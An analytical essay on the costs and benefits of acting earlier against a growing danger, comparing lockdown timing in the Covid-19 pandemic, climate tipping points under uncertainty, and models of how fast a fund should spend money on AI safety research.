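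The simple calculation predicts that acting one week earlier avoids 80% of infections, and two weeks earlier 96%. It works well for the New York area, where one week avoids 83%, the reduction expected from a doubling time of 2.7 days. For the rest of the country, the preprint's figures imply a reduction of only 49%. Slower early growth is probably one reason, and the fixed end date is another. Acting earlier removes a week of rapid growth but adds a week at the end, and in Chicago and Los Angeles cases were still level or rising in early May, so the added week contained many infections.

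Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, writing under the same title, thought the study was of limited use because it lumped all the measures together. A government cannot learn from it which measures to introduce earlier.

On 16 March 2020, the British government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The official inquiry concluded in 2025 that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*). According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the figure came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

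That team's published study, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), gives the same difference. The team fitted a detailed model of care homes, hospital treatment and the wider community to data on deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys. They estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down one week later would have raised them to 132,800. The delay adds about 84,000 deaths, whereas the earlier lockdown prevents 23,000. This is partly because multiplying deaths by a given factor adds more than dividing by it removes. The factor is also larger for the delay, which multiplies deaths by 2.7, while the earlier lockdown divides them by 1.9.

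A fall of 47% is far short of 80%, and *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why. In its analysis, confirmed cases in England rose by about 21% a day until 20–23 March and by 6% a day until early April, then fell by about 4% a day. These changes came some days after the government's announcements because people take time to develop symptoms and get tested.

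Arnold and colleagues estimated the effect of moving both the advice of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, which removes a week of growth at 21% a day. Cases fall by 74%, exactly the reduction expected from removing seven days of growth at that rate. If only the lockdown moves, the week removed is one in which the advice was already starting to work. Removing seven days of growth at 6% a day would reduce cases by only 33%. The Imperial estimate lies between 33% and 74%, which is plausible because the advice took time to have its full effect.

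| One week earlier | What moves | Reduction | Doubling time that would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | All measures | 80% | 3 days |
| Pei and colleagues, New York area | All measures | 83% of cases | 2.7 days |
| Pei and colleagues, United States | All measures | 57% of cases | 5.8 days |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Advice and lockdown | 74% of cases | 3.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, England | Lockdown | 47% of deaths | 7.6 days |

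Care homes probably account for some of the remaining gap. They had about 28% of the deaths, and infections there kept rising during the lockdown, so its start date had less direct influence on them.

### Were infections already falling?

People can reduce their contacts before anyone orders them to. Reports of possible Covid-19 to the health service's telephone and online services fell in every region of England from 18 March, according to *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways*. These reports are only a rough guide to infections, because they include people with other illnesses and depend on how readily people report symptoms.

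An earlier lockdown helps less if contacts are already falling. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, finds that starting most of the lockdowns one or two weeks sooner would have prevented many hospital admissions. The second lockdown followed a period of declining contact, and moving its date by one week had no clear effect.

The statistician Simon Wood takes the objection further in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021). He worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using what doctors knew about the time from infection to death, to find a smooth curve of infections that would produce the observed deaths. He did this without assuming that the lockdown caused any change. His curve peaks before the lockdown. Fatal infections in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, began to fall only a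 day or two later.

A method that assumes smoothness could blur a sudden drop and place the peak too early. Wood tested this on artificial data in which infections doubled every three days until lockdown, then immediately fell by 80%. The method put the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one. He then relaxed the smoothness assumption around that date until the method placed the peak correctly. When he applied the relaxed version to the real death data, it still suggested that infections were declining before lockdown. He writes that this does not prove the timing, and that nobody can now be certain because Britain did not test random samples of people in those weeks.

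In the Imperial model, by contrast, each patient was still infecting well over one other person just before lockdown. Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt that model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* and criticised its many assumptions, which are hard to check because they interact. Wood reports that the rebuilt version, which drops some of the strongest assumptions about the lockdown, agrees with his own curve.

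Suppose Wood is right and infections peaked on, for example, 19 March. A lockdown on 16 March would have prevented three days of growth instead of seven. At a three-day doubling time, this would have halved the peak, or reduced it by somewhat less if growth was already slowing. Infections would also have fallen faster afterwards, since Wood accepts that lockdown reduced transmission further. His result is therefore a stronger objection to the lockdown itself than to acting sooner. If the advice of 16 March was enough to make infections fall, giving it on 9 March would have saved many lives with much less disruption. The Inquiry similarly thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

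Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, GB News reports. They have a point about precision, since even if the Imperial model is right, the lives saved could be anywhere from 10,000 to 33,000. But any estimate of what a different date would have done needs some kind of model. Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler one, which needs no assumption about how many people each patient infects, and found a larger benefit. Their result does depend on the assumption that government measures caused the slowdown. If people were reacting to news of deaths in Italy, an earlier announcement might have had less effect.

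### Infections avoided or only postponed

When a lockdown ends, most people can still catch the disease, so the lockdown may have only delayed some infections. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. Their count of lives saved stops on 1 July, so it excludes deaths from such a wave.

The estimates for November show how much immunity from the first wave mattered. During the second lockdown, each patient infected 0.88 others on average. Without that immunity, the number would have been 1.05. If an earlier first lockdown had halved the immunity, the number would have been about 0.97, and infections would hardly have fallen. England would then have needed stricter measures in November or a longer lockdown.

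Postponing an infection still saved lives in 2020, because treatment was improving. The share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by its end. Britain authorised its first vaccine in December, so people who avoided infection until then had a good chance of being vaccinated before they caught the virus.

If there is no vaccine or better treatment to wait for, the earliest start may not be the best. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* is about measures that a country can keep up for only a limited time. If a country can manage only one short lockdown and uses it when there are few cases, infections resume afterwards in a population with almost no immunity, and the epidemic can grow nearly as large as it would have without the lockdown. But it is hard to know in advance what people will tolerate, and they may accept strict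 measures for much longer once they know how deadly the disease is.

### The cost of starting earlier

Starting a lockdown a week sooner can shorten it, because there are fewer cases to bring down. Arnold and colleagues calculated how long daily cases would have taken to fall to their actual 1 June level if all measures had started a week earlier. The lockdown would have lasted 35 days instead of 69, ending on 21 April. The earlier start avoids a week of growth at 21% a day, which would take about 33 days to reverse with cases falling by 4% a day. This accounts for almost all of the difference.

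The government might not have dared to reopen so soon. Suppose it does so with probability p, and otherwise ends the lockdown on the original date. Starting a week early then adds seven days for certain and saves 41 days with probability p, so it shortens the expected lockdown if p is above about 17%. In that case, even someone who gave no weight to the lives saved should prefer the earlier start.

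A week of lockdown at the start also prevents more deaths than a week at the end. In the Imperial model, starting one week earlier prevents 23,000 deaths in the first wave, while extending the lockdown by two weeks prevents 8,300 by 2 December, or roughly 4,000 a week. These figures cover different periods, and a larger second wave would narrow the gap, but it is wide enough that starting a week earlier looks worthwhile even if the lockdown also ends a week earlier.

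Wood estimates that Britain's measures cost about ten times the £30,000 per year of life saved that the health service would normally pay for a drug. He also fears that the economic damage will shorten lives by increasing poverty. If he is right, long lockdowns are very hard to justify, so starting earlier is more attractive if it shortens the lockdown or allows milder measures instead.

The case for acting a week earlier is weaker when the government does not yet know that an epidemic is coming. In simulations by Hellewell and colleagues, more than 40% of outbreaks with five initial cases ended without any contact tracing, because of chance and the isolation of sick people. A national lockdown at that stage would often have been unnecessary, while contact tracing would have cost far less and worked best. Waiting for more information can be worthwhile when a danger grows slowly, but an epidemic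 that doubles every three days is five times larger after a week.

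## Cutting emissions now or waiting to learn about climate thresholds

Climate change develops over decades, which leaves time to learn. A government that delays cutting greenhouse gas emissions for ten years may discover that the damage it feared was never likely, in which case it will have saved the cost of the cuts, or that some of the damage has become permanent. The basic model does not include learning, so it cannot be used to weigh these two possibilities.

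Permanent damage could come from tipping elements, which are large parts of the Earth system that can change into a different state when warming passes a level called the tipping point. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller, Högner and colleagues, 2024) studies four of them: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Past the tipping point, the change sustains itself. For instance, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Lowering the temperature again will often not restore the ice.

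Scientists can only estimate where the tipping points lie, using evidence from ancient climates and computer models. Most detailed climate models lack ice sheets that respond to warming, so they cannot simulate an ice sheet's collapse or the effect of its meltwater on ocean currents. Some parts of the climate system also respond to temperature only indirectly. The Amazon needs enough moisture, and the Atlantic currents depend on how much fresh water enters the ocean. Estimates of the Amazon's tipping point range from 2°C to 6°C of warming above pre-industrial levels.

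### A two-period example

Suppose cutting emissions now costs 10 and cutting them later costs 14, after allowing for the interest saved by paying later. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, meaning that continued emissions would cross the threshold. By the later date, everyone will know whether the danger is real. If it is, emissions cross the threshold during the wait with probability q, causing a loss of 1,000.

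Acting now costs 10 whatever the truth is. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger, and 14 + 1,000q on average if there is. Acting now is therefore better when

10 < 0.3 × (14 + 1,000q)

which means when q is above about 1.9%. This q corresponds to the gain in the basic model, given that the danger is real, so it counts only the extra probability of crossing the threshold that waiting causes.

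The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| Danger is real with probability 10% | 8.6% |
| Danger is real with probability 50% | 0.6% |
| Acting now costs 5 | 0.3% |
| Acting now costs 20 | 5.3% |
| Acting later costs 10 | 2.3% |
| Acting later costs 28 | 0.5% |
| Crossing the threshold costs 100 | 19% |
| Crossing the threshold costs 10,000 | 0.2% |

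If the danger is more than 71% likely to be real, acting now is cheaper even when waiting is perfectly safe, because the government will probably have to pay the 14 anyway. If the danger is less than 1% likely to be real, waiting is better for any q.

### If the information never comes

The only advantage of waiting in the example is that, in the 70% of cases without a real danger, the government learns this in time and never pays the 14, which saves 9.8 on average. But waiting also raises the price by 4 and adds an expected loss of 300q, so the net gain from waiting is 5.8 − 300q.

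Economists use "option value" for both quantities. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that one tradition uses the term for the value of learning once the decision has been put off, which corresponds to the 9.8, and the other uses it for the net value of putting the decision off.

Without the information, the 9.8 disappears. The government will eventually have to decide knowing no more than it does today. If a real danger is certain to end in catastrophe when nobody acts, never acting costs 300 on average, so the government will end up paying 14 for what it could have had for 10. It should act now even if q is zero. (Doing nothing at all is cheapest only if a real danger, left alone, has less than a 3.3% chance of ever crossing the threshold.)

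More realistically, the information arrives in time with some probability r. Waiting then costs 14 − 9.8r + 300q. Acting now is better if r is 50% and q is above 0.3%, or if r is below 41%, whatever the value of q.

Research could also give a false all-clear, so that the government never acts against a real danger. An error rate of 2% is enough to make acting now the better choice, even if nothing can go wrong during the wait.

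In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (1998) saw little evidence that uncertainty about the social cost of global warming would ever be resolved, rather than estimates just changing from year to year. Researchers have learned a lot about tipping points since then, but the four-degree range for the Amazon is still very wide. Someone who plans to wait ten years for a clear answer should probably set r well below one.

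### Sunk money and lasting carbon

The theory began in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry considered choices such as whether to develop a wilderness whose future value is unknown. People who preserve the wilderness can still build on it if they later find that few of them care about it, but if they build first, they cannot get it back if they come to value it. The prospect of learning more therefore adds value to preservation, which is known as the irreversibility effect.

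Carbon dioxide seems to be a similar case, because it stays in the air for a very long time. Many economists concluded that the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions more now. But spending on emissions cuts can be irreversible too. A power company that has replaced its coal plant cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains the conflict in terms of regret. If only the pollution is permanent, the government can relax its limits after good news but cannot undo past emissions after bad news. Only bad news causes regret, so the government should allow less pollution now. If the pollution clears quickly and only the equipment is permanent, the government should spend less now, because good news would mean the equipment was unnecessary and cause regret.

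The two-period example assumes the whole cost of 10 is sunk. If the government could recover 5 of it on learning that there was no danger, acting now would cost 6.5 on average, and the critical value of q would fall from 1.9% to 0.8%. If it could recover more than 8.3, acting now would be better for any q. Measures that are easy to abandon are therefore worth starting sooner than permanent ones.

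Whether irreversible emissions or sunk investment has the stronger effect depends on the model. According to Pindyck, the economist Charles Kolstad showed in 1992 that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if none of the cost of cutting them is sunk, but can call for lower or higher emissions if some of it is. When Kolstad later added learning to a standard model of the climate and the economy, only the sunk investment mattered, because warming was slow enough that people could always make up for early emissions by cutting a little more later.

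Kolstad's later result depends on people being able to correct the mistake. Pindyck's general rule is that irreversibility affects today's choice only if it might prevent people from doing what they want later. If costs and benefits are both proportional to emissions, the carbon in the air matters to that choice only if people might one day want to push emissions below zero. In 2006 Pindyck found that hard to imagine. In a 2024 study by Möller and colleagues, every path that reaches net zero emissions by 2100 and stays there relies on removing some carbon dioxide from the air, though nobody has yet done this on a large scale.

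Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that general theory does not determine whether the irreversibility effect holds for global warming. In 1980 the economist Epstein had derived one condition that guarantees the effect and another that guarantees its opposite, but even the simplest model of global warming meets neither. In a working paper of the same title, Ulph and Ulph also added learning to an empirical model. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that scientific progress can instead justify earlier prevention, depending on how people value gains and losses in consumption.

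The delay can be considerable. In Pindyck's 1998 model, the social cost of each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and society can make one permanent cut in emissions. An ordinary cost-benefit test recommends the cut once the social cost reaches a certain level. If society can wait and watch, it should hold off until the social cost reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no overall trend in the social cost and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the social cost is twice as high as the ordinary test requires. Waiting is better in this case because the cut commits society to a large sunk cost, while a short delay adds only a little pollution.

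That reasoning fails if a little more pollution could cross a threshold, and Pindyck's 1998 model has no thresholds. His 2006 review covers models that allow a catastrophe. In these models, if the hazard rate is constant regardless of emissions, people should pollute more, since restraint would not protect them. If the rate rises steeply with the amount of pollution in the air, they should pollute less. If it rises only slightly, the best policy could be to pollute either more or less. In another model, a catastrophe follows when pollution passes an unknown critical level, and the best policy is to keep pollution within fixed bounds. But these models more or less assumed the catastrophe, and by 2006 researchers had done very little to estimate how likely one was.

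### How tipping risk grows with an overshoot

Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The world will probably exceed that level, at least for a time. Möller and colleagues estimate how much the height and length of such an overshoot matter.

They give each element a state x, which is near −1 when the element is intact and near +1 when it has tipped. Leaving aside the effects of the elements on each other, the state changes at the rate

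dx/dt = (x − x³ + 0.385 × ΔT/T_c) / τ

where ΔT is the warming, T_c is the tipping point, and τ is larger for slower elements. When ΔT exceeds T_c, the intact state is no longer stable and x begins to move towards +1. If the planet cools soon enough, x moves back. If x has already gone too far, the element tips anyway, and it stays tipped even when warming returns to zero. Just above the tipping point, the time available is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the excess, so an overshoot four times as far above T_c can last about half as long.

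The tipping points, the response times and the links between elements are uncertain, so the researchers ran the model with 11,000 combinations of values for them. They did this for ten emissions scenarios, each with nine possible temperature paths, giving 990,000 simulations in total. The tipping risk is the share of simulations in which at least one of the four elements has tipped.

| Scenario | Peak warming | Tipping risk by 2300 | Range |
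|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 policies until 2100, then back to 1.5°C | 3.3°C | 45% | 23–71% |
| 2020 pledges until 2100, then back to 1.5°C | 2.7°C | 30% | 10–56% |
| Gradual cuts, back to 1.5°C by 2215 | 1.7°C | 4% | 0–24% |
| Heavy carbon removal, back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 1.7°C | 2% | up to 10% |
| Overshoot of less than 0.1°C | below 1.6°C | below 1% | 0–7% |

Warming peaks at almost the same level in the third and fourth rows, but in the third it stays above 1.5°C for about a century longer, and the risk is twice as high. Over this period, though, the peak temperature matters more than the time spent above 1.5°C. Each extra 0.1°C of peak warming adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points of risk when the peak is below 2°C, and more than 3 points when it is above 2.5°C. Most of this acceleration comes from the Amazon, because estimates of its tipping point start at 2°C.

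The length of an overshoot matters more for the ice sheets, which take 500 to 15,000 years to tip once they start. A few decades of overshoot may do them little harm, but permanent warming of 1.5°C gives a tipping risk of more than 50% over 50,000 years. The researchers conclude that temperatures should eventually return to less than 1°C above pre-industrial levels.

These results give a rough idea of q. In the two-period example, acting now is better if waiting adds more than 0.58 percentage points to the overall probability of the loss (0.3 times 1.93%). At 1 to 1.5 points per 0.1°C, a delay that raises the peak by about 0.05°C is enough. This assumes that tipping costs 100 times as much as acting now. If it costs ten times as much, the delay would have to raise the peak by around half a degree.

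The percentages mostly reflect ignorance about where the tipping points lie. If scientists learned exactly where they are, the 45% would move towards 0% or 100%, so learning could be very valuable. The model is very simple, and the strengths of the links between elements come from a survey of experts. Möller and colleagues think the true risks may be higher, because the model leaves out the carbon that a dying rainforest would release and the chance that rapid warming could trigger tipping at a lower temperature.

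*The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), a broader assessment, concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point. The central estimate for that tipping point is 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1°C to 1.5°C, and the world has warmed by about 1.4°C, according to IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point*. Reefs are not among the four elements in the 2024 study. Including them would raise its tipping risk to close to 100% in every scenario that reaches 1.5°C, so the study's percentages depend heavily on which elements it counts.

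The 2025 report also urges governments to keep the overshoot as small as possible. This advice only weakly confirms the earlier study, since Jonathan Donges and Nico Wunderling worked on both. The reefs show how learning can come too late, because people are becoming confident about this tipping point while they are passing it.

### What a delay costs

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, calculated the cost of delaying a carbon price, which is a charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Their model starts in 2015 and has further decision dates in 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. At each date, people learn more about how fragile the climate is, then choose how far to cut emissions. They may also hit a tipping point, which causes permanent damage.

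To measure the cost of delay, the researchers ruled out any cuts during the first period. They then calculated how much extra consumption people would need in each year of that period to be as well off as under the best policy. People would need 11% more a year for a five-year delay, 23% for ten years and 36% for fifteen. The total grows roughly with the square of the delay, because a longer delay raises the yearly percentage and applies it to more years. With world household consumption of about $40 trillion a year, one year of delay costs about $1 trillion and ten years about $100 trillion. In the basic model, by contrast, doubling a short delay only doubles the loss.

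These figures come from a model built in 2019 and compare the best possible policy with no cuts at all. Real governments have done something in between. The results also depend on the assumed likelihood of a catastrophe at high temperatures. The main version sets the global tipping point at 6°C, a choice Daniel and colleagues concede may be arbitrary.

In the model, the best carbon price starts high and then falls, partly because early cuts insure against bad news that would arrive too late to act on. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen argue instead, in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, that the price should rise because damage from warming grows with the economy, and that learning about the damage only slows the rise. Both sides want governments to put a price on carbon.

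In his 1998 model, Pindyck assumes that a cut in emissions commits society permanently and that no catastrophe can happen, and he finds that uncertainty favours waiting. Daniel and colleagues let people change the size of the cuts at every date and make tipping permanent, and they find that waiting is very expensive. The opposite results are unsurprising, because each model includes mainly one kind of irreversibility, in the cuts or in the climate, while real climate policy involves both. Closing a coal plant early is a sunk cost, but nobody has to decide today what to close in 2060, so Pindyck's assumption of a single permanent commitment seems less realistic than cuts that can change over time.

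Other research supports the assumption that acting later costs more. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* estimates the cheapest way to keep warming to 2°C from different starting dates. With a start in 1980, yearly costs would have taken 50 years to reach 3% of world output and peaked at 13%. With a start in 2020, they reach 3% within five years and peak at 16%.

*Hedging our bet on forest permanence* considers the smaller decision of how to respond if forests store less carbon than planned. An immediate response raises the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C by 22%, while a response five years late raises it by 48%. If late action in the two-period example were that much more expensive, costing 22 instead of 14, the critical value of q would fall from 1.9% to 1.1%.

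A late start may also put the target out of reach, however much is spent. *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions* describes a comparison of three models by Luderer and colleagues, in which the 2°C target became unachievable if climate policy waited until 2030. Scenarios with heavy carbon removal are more optimistic, but they depend on the removal working at scale. In the example, the chance that late action no longer works has almost exactly the same effect as q, because both lead to the loss of 1,000.

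## When a fund should spend its money on AI safety

A charitable fund can spend a given sum only once, unlike a government, which can cut emissions this year and again next year. If the fund invests a million dollars instead of spending it, the money will probably be worth more in ten years. The fund has to decide how to spread its spending over time without knowing when the danger will come. The research on this problem mostly concerns money and labour for making AGI safe.

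Suppose the fund earns a return of r a year after inflation, and AGI arrives at a constant rate of λ a year. Waiting n years multiplies the money by e^(rn), but the money helps only if AGI has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−λn). If a dollar of safety work always achieved the same amount, waiting would be better whenever r was larger than λ. At a return of 5%, waiting would be better if the median date of AGI were more than 14 years away.

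This rule is too simple, because the value of a dollar of work also depends on when the work happens and how much others do.

### Which work to do first

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considers hours of work instead of dollars. His main argument for working later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another risk was larger, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Like the option value of waiting in the climate example, nearsightedness is a reason to act when more is known. Ord thinks that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as if it were done later.

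Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting means working out a field's direction, and a field that corrects its direction early wastes fewer years. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence, which is why people usually take a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using money or labour now to have more of it later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, and Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work. A hundredfold return would take growth of about 20% a year for 25 years. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

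Some work also has to start early because its stages cannot overlap. Ord calls this serial depth. Builders cannot put up the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, and deep research may need a long sequence of discoveries. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others, since the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most. But in Benson-Tilsen's example, the ten stages of alignment research take 20 years on average. If that is right, serial depth is a strong reason to start early.

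Ord concluded that people working on existential risk should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more research on specific risks until later. Money and political influence hold their value well because people can use them against whichever threat turns out to matter. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that gives a field enough standing to attract other academics. A commenter added that a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers, because people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it.

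The advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his own median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. That date is close to the survey's 2040, but it is only 12 years away, whereas 2040 was 26 years away when Ord gave the advice.

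Growth therefore has less time to compound. At 20% a year, an hour of recruiting now becomes about nine hours of work by 2038, instead of a hundred. Nearsightedness should also matter less, since a threat 12 years away is easier to foresee than one 26 years away. Both changes favour specific research, and the decade in which Ord wanted more groundwork ended in 2024.

The EA Forum revisited the article in January 2026 and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One reader thought so, because the movement still lacked the talent and influence needed for big problems. Only a few people replied, and nobody can observe what the alternative would have achieved.

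A median also leaves out most of what Ord now believes about when transformative AI will arrive. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Work that suits a three-year timeline may be nearly useless on a hundred-year one, and vice versa.

### Early AI receives less work in total

The day after Ord's article appeared, another commenter noted that if safety work keeps growing, early workers will have done a larger share of the total if AI comes soon than if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a model around a similar idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compares an extra unit of work on early AI, which arrives within 20 years, with an extra unit on later AI, which arrives in 20 to 70 years.

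The model starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each of the four tenfold ranges in between is equally likely. If the probability is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort, x, and every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/x, so one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points when the total is 100 and about 0.011 points when it is 1,000.

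If AI comes early, researchers will have had less time to work on the problem, so x will be smaller and an extra unit will be worth more. Let p be the probability of each scenario, and let n be the relevance of work done today, which is lower when nearsightedness is worse. Writing 1 for early AI and 2 for later AI,

value of work on early AI / value of work on later AI = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (x₂/x₁)

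Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from fellow researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They estimated the first ratio after a discussion and the others without one.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort, later to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
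| Past effort, later to early | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. The advantage would disappear once early AI received a third as much total effort as later AI (0.22 × 1.5), instead of a tenth.

This calculation assumes that work done today does not lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that all work on a problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. If past effort is h, one extra unit raises it by the fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by that fraction until AI arrives. Success depends on the logarithm of the total, so the gain is the same whether AI arrives in 10 years or in 50. Only the probabilities and the past effort now matter:

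(p₁/p₂) × (h₂/h₁) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on later AI is then worth about one and a half times as much as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to be between the two models, and he concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude. He thinks work on later AI is mainly useful for attracting more people and money. He also sees the results as weak evidence that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

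The estimates vary too much to support a stronger claim. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt notes that using a different researcher's numbers could reverse the conclusion.

The result depends just as much on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total effort, x, an extra unit would be worth 1/√x, and the factor of 10 in the first model would shrink to 3.2. The result would be 1.04, which makes the two options nearly equal. Without diminishing returns, the factor would be 1 and work on later AI would be worth three times as much.

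Repeating the exercise in 2026 may give a very different first ratio. Ord's median of 2038 puts the probability of early AI (now meaning before 2046) above one half, so the ratio is above 1. If the other medians still held, the first model would give more than 15 and the second more than 3, both in favour of early AI. But those medians may well have changed. If most work in the past decade has been on early AI, past effort no longer favours it, and the advantage in the second model could vanish.

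Cotton-Barratt also suspects that people avoid preparing for early AI because of how it would look to others if AI came later. If early AI has a 1% chance, someone who prepares for it will appear to have wasted years of work 99 times out of 100, even if the decision was sensible. He admits there may also be a bias toward this work, because people like problems that are close and concrete.

### How fast to spend the money

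Cotton-Barratt's models compare kinds of work, while *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how much a fund should spend each year. The paper models a single funder with $4 billion who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides the money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The paper uses optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a series of decisions when each one affects what is possible later.

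If M is the fund's capital, R its stock of research and I its stock of influence, and the funder spends u a year on research and v on influence, their best guesses give

dM/dt = rM − u − v

dR/dt = u^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × v^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on u and v are well below 1, so returns to spending diminish quickly, and doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date, while influence loses 25%, which halves it in under three years. Influence is easier to gain for a funder who already has some, but c falls as other groups compete for the developers' attention, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015.

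Research and influence together make up preparedness, S, and each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, it goes well with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, and l sets how steep it is. More preparedness hardly helps at first, then helps a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, discounts the product by 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work useless, and adds up the yearly results.

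Users can also include a late warning, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Spending 10% of that money over six months raises the final result by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raises it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer leave the warning out of their main results. They were surprised to find that including it also raises the best rate of spending before the warning.

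Diminishing returns are a strong reason not to save everything. If research output is proportional to annual spending raised to the power 0.3, spending $1 million in each of ten years produces ten times as much research as spending $1 million in one year, ignoring any research that goes out of date. To produce that much in a single year, the fund would have to spend over $2 billion.

Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders in 2022 were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. The table shows the best average rate for 2022–2030 and, in brackets, how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% every year. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

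| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (38% better) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The bottom row contains ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably close, but slower spending if it is further off. The S-shaped curve is a likely reason. A funder on the flat part at the bottom gains little from spending a moderate amount now, and may do better to save until they can pay for enough work to reach the steep part. Saving takes time, which the funder does not have if AGI is due in 2030.

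The best spending schedule usually does 5–15% better than the natural default of spending exactly what the fund earns, which keeps its capital constant. In Cook and Corlouer's example, 10% more capital raises the result by 4.7% and 50% more raises it by 22%, so the better schedule improves the result about as much as increasing the fund by between a tenth and a third. If the chance of success is around 30%, the better schedule adds between 1.5 and 4 percentage points.

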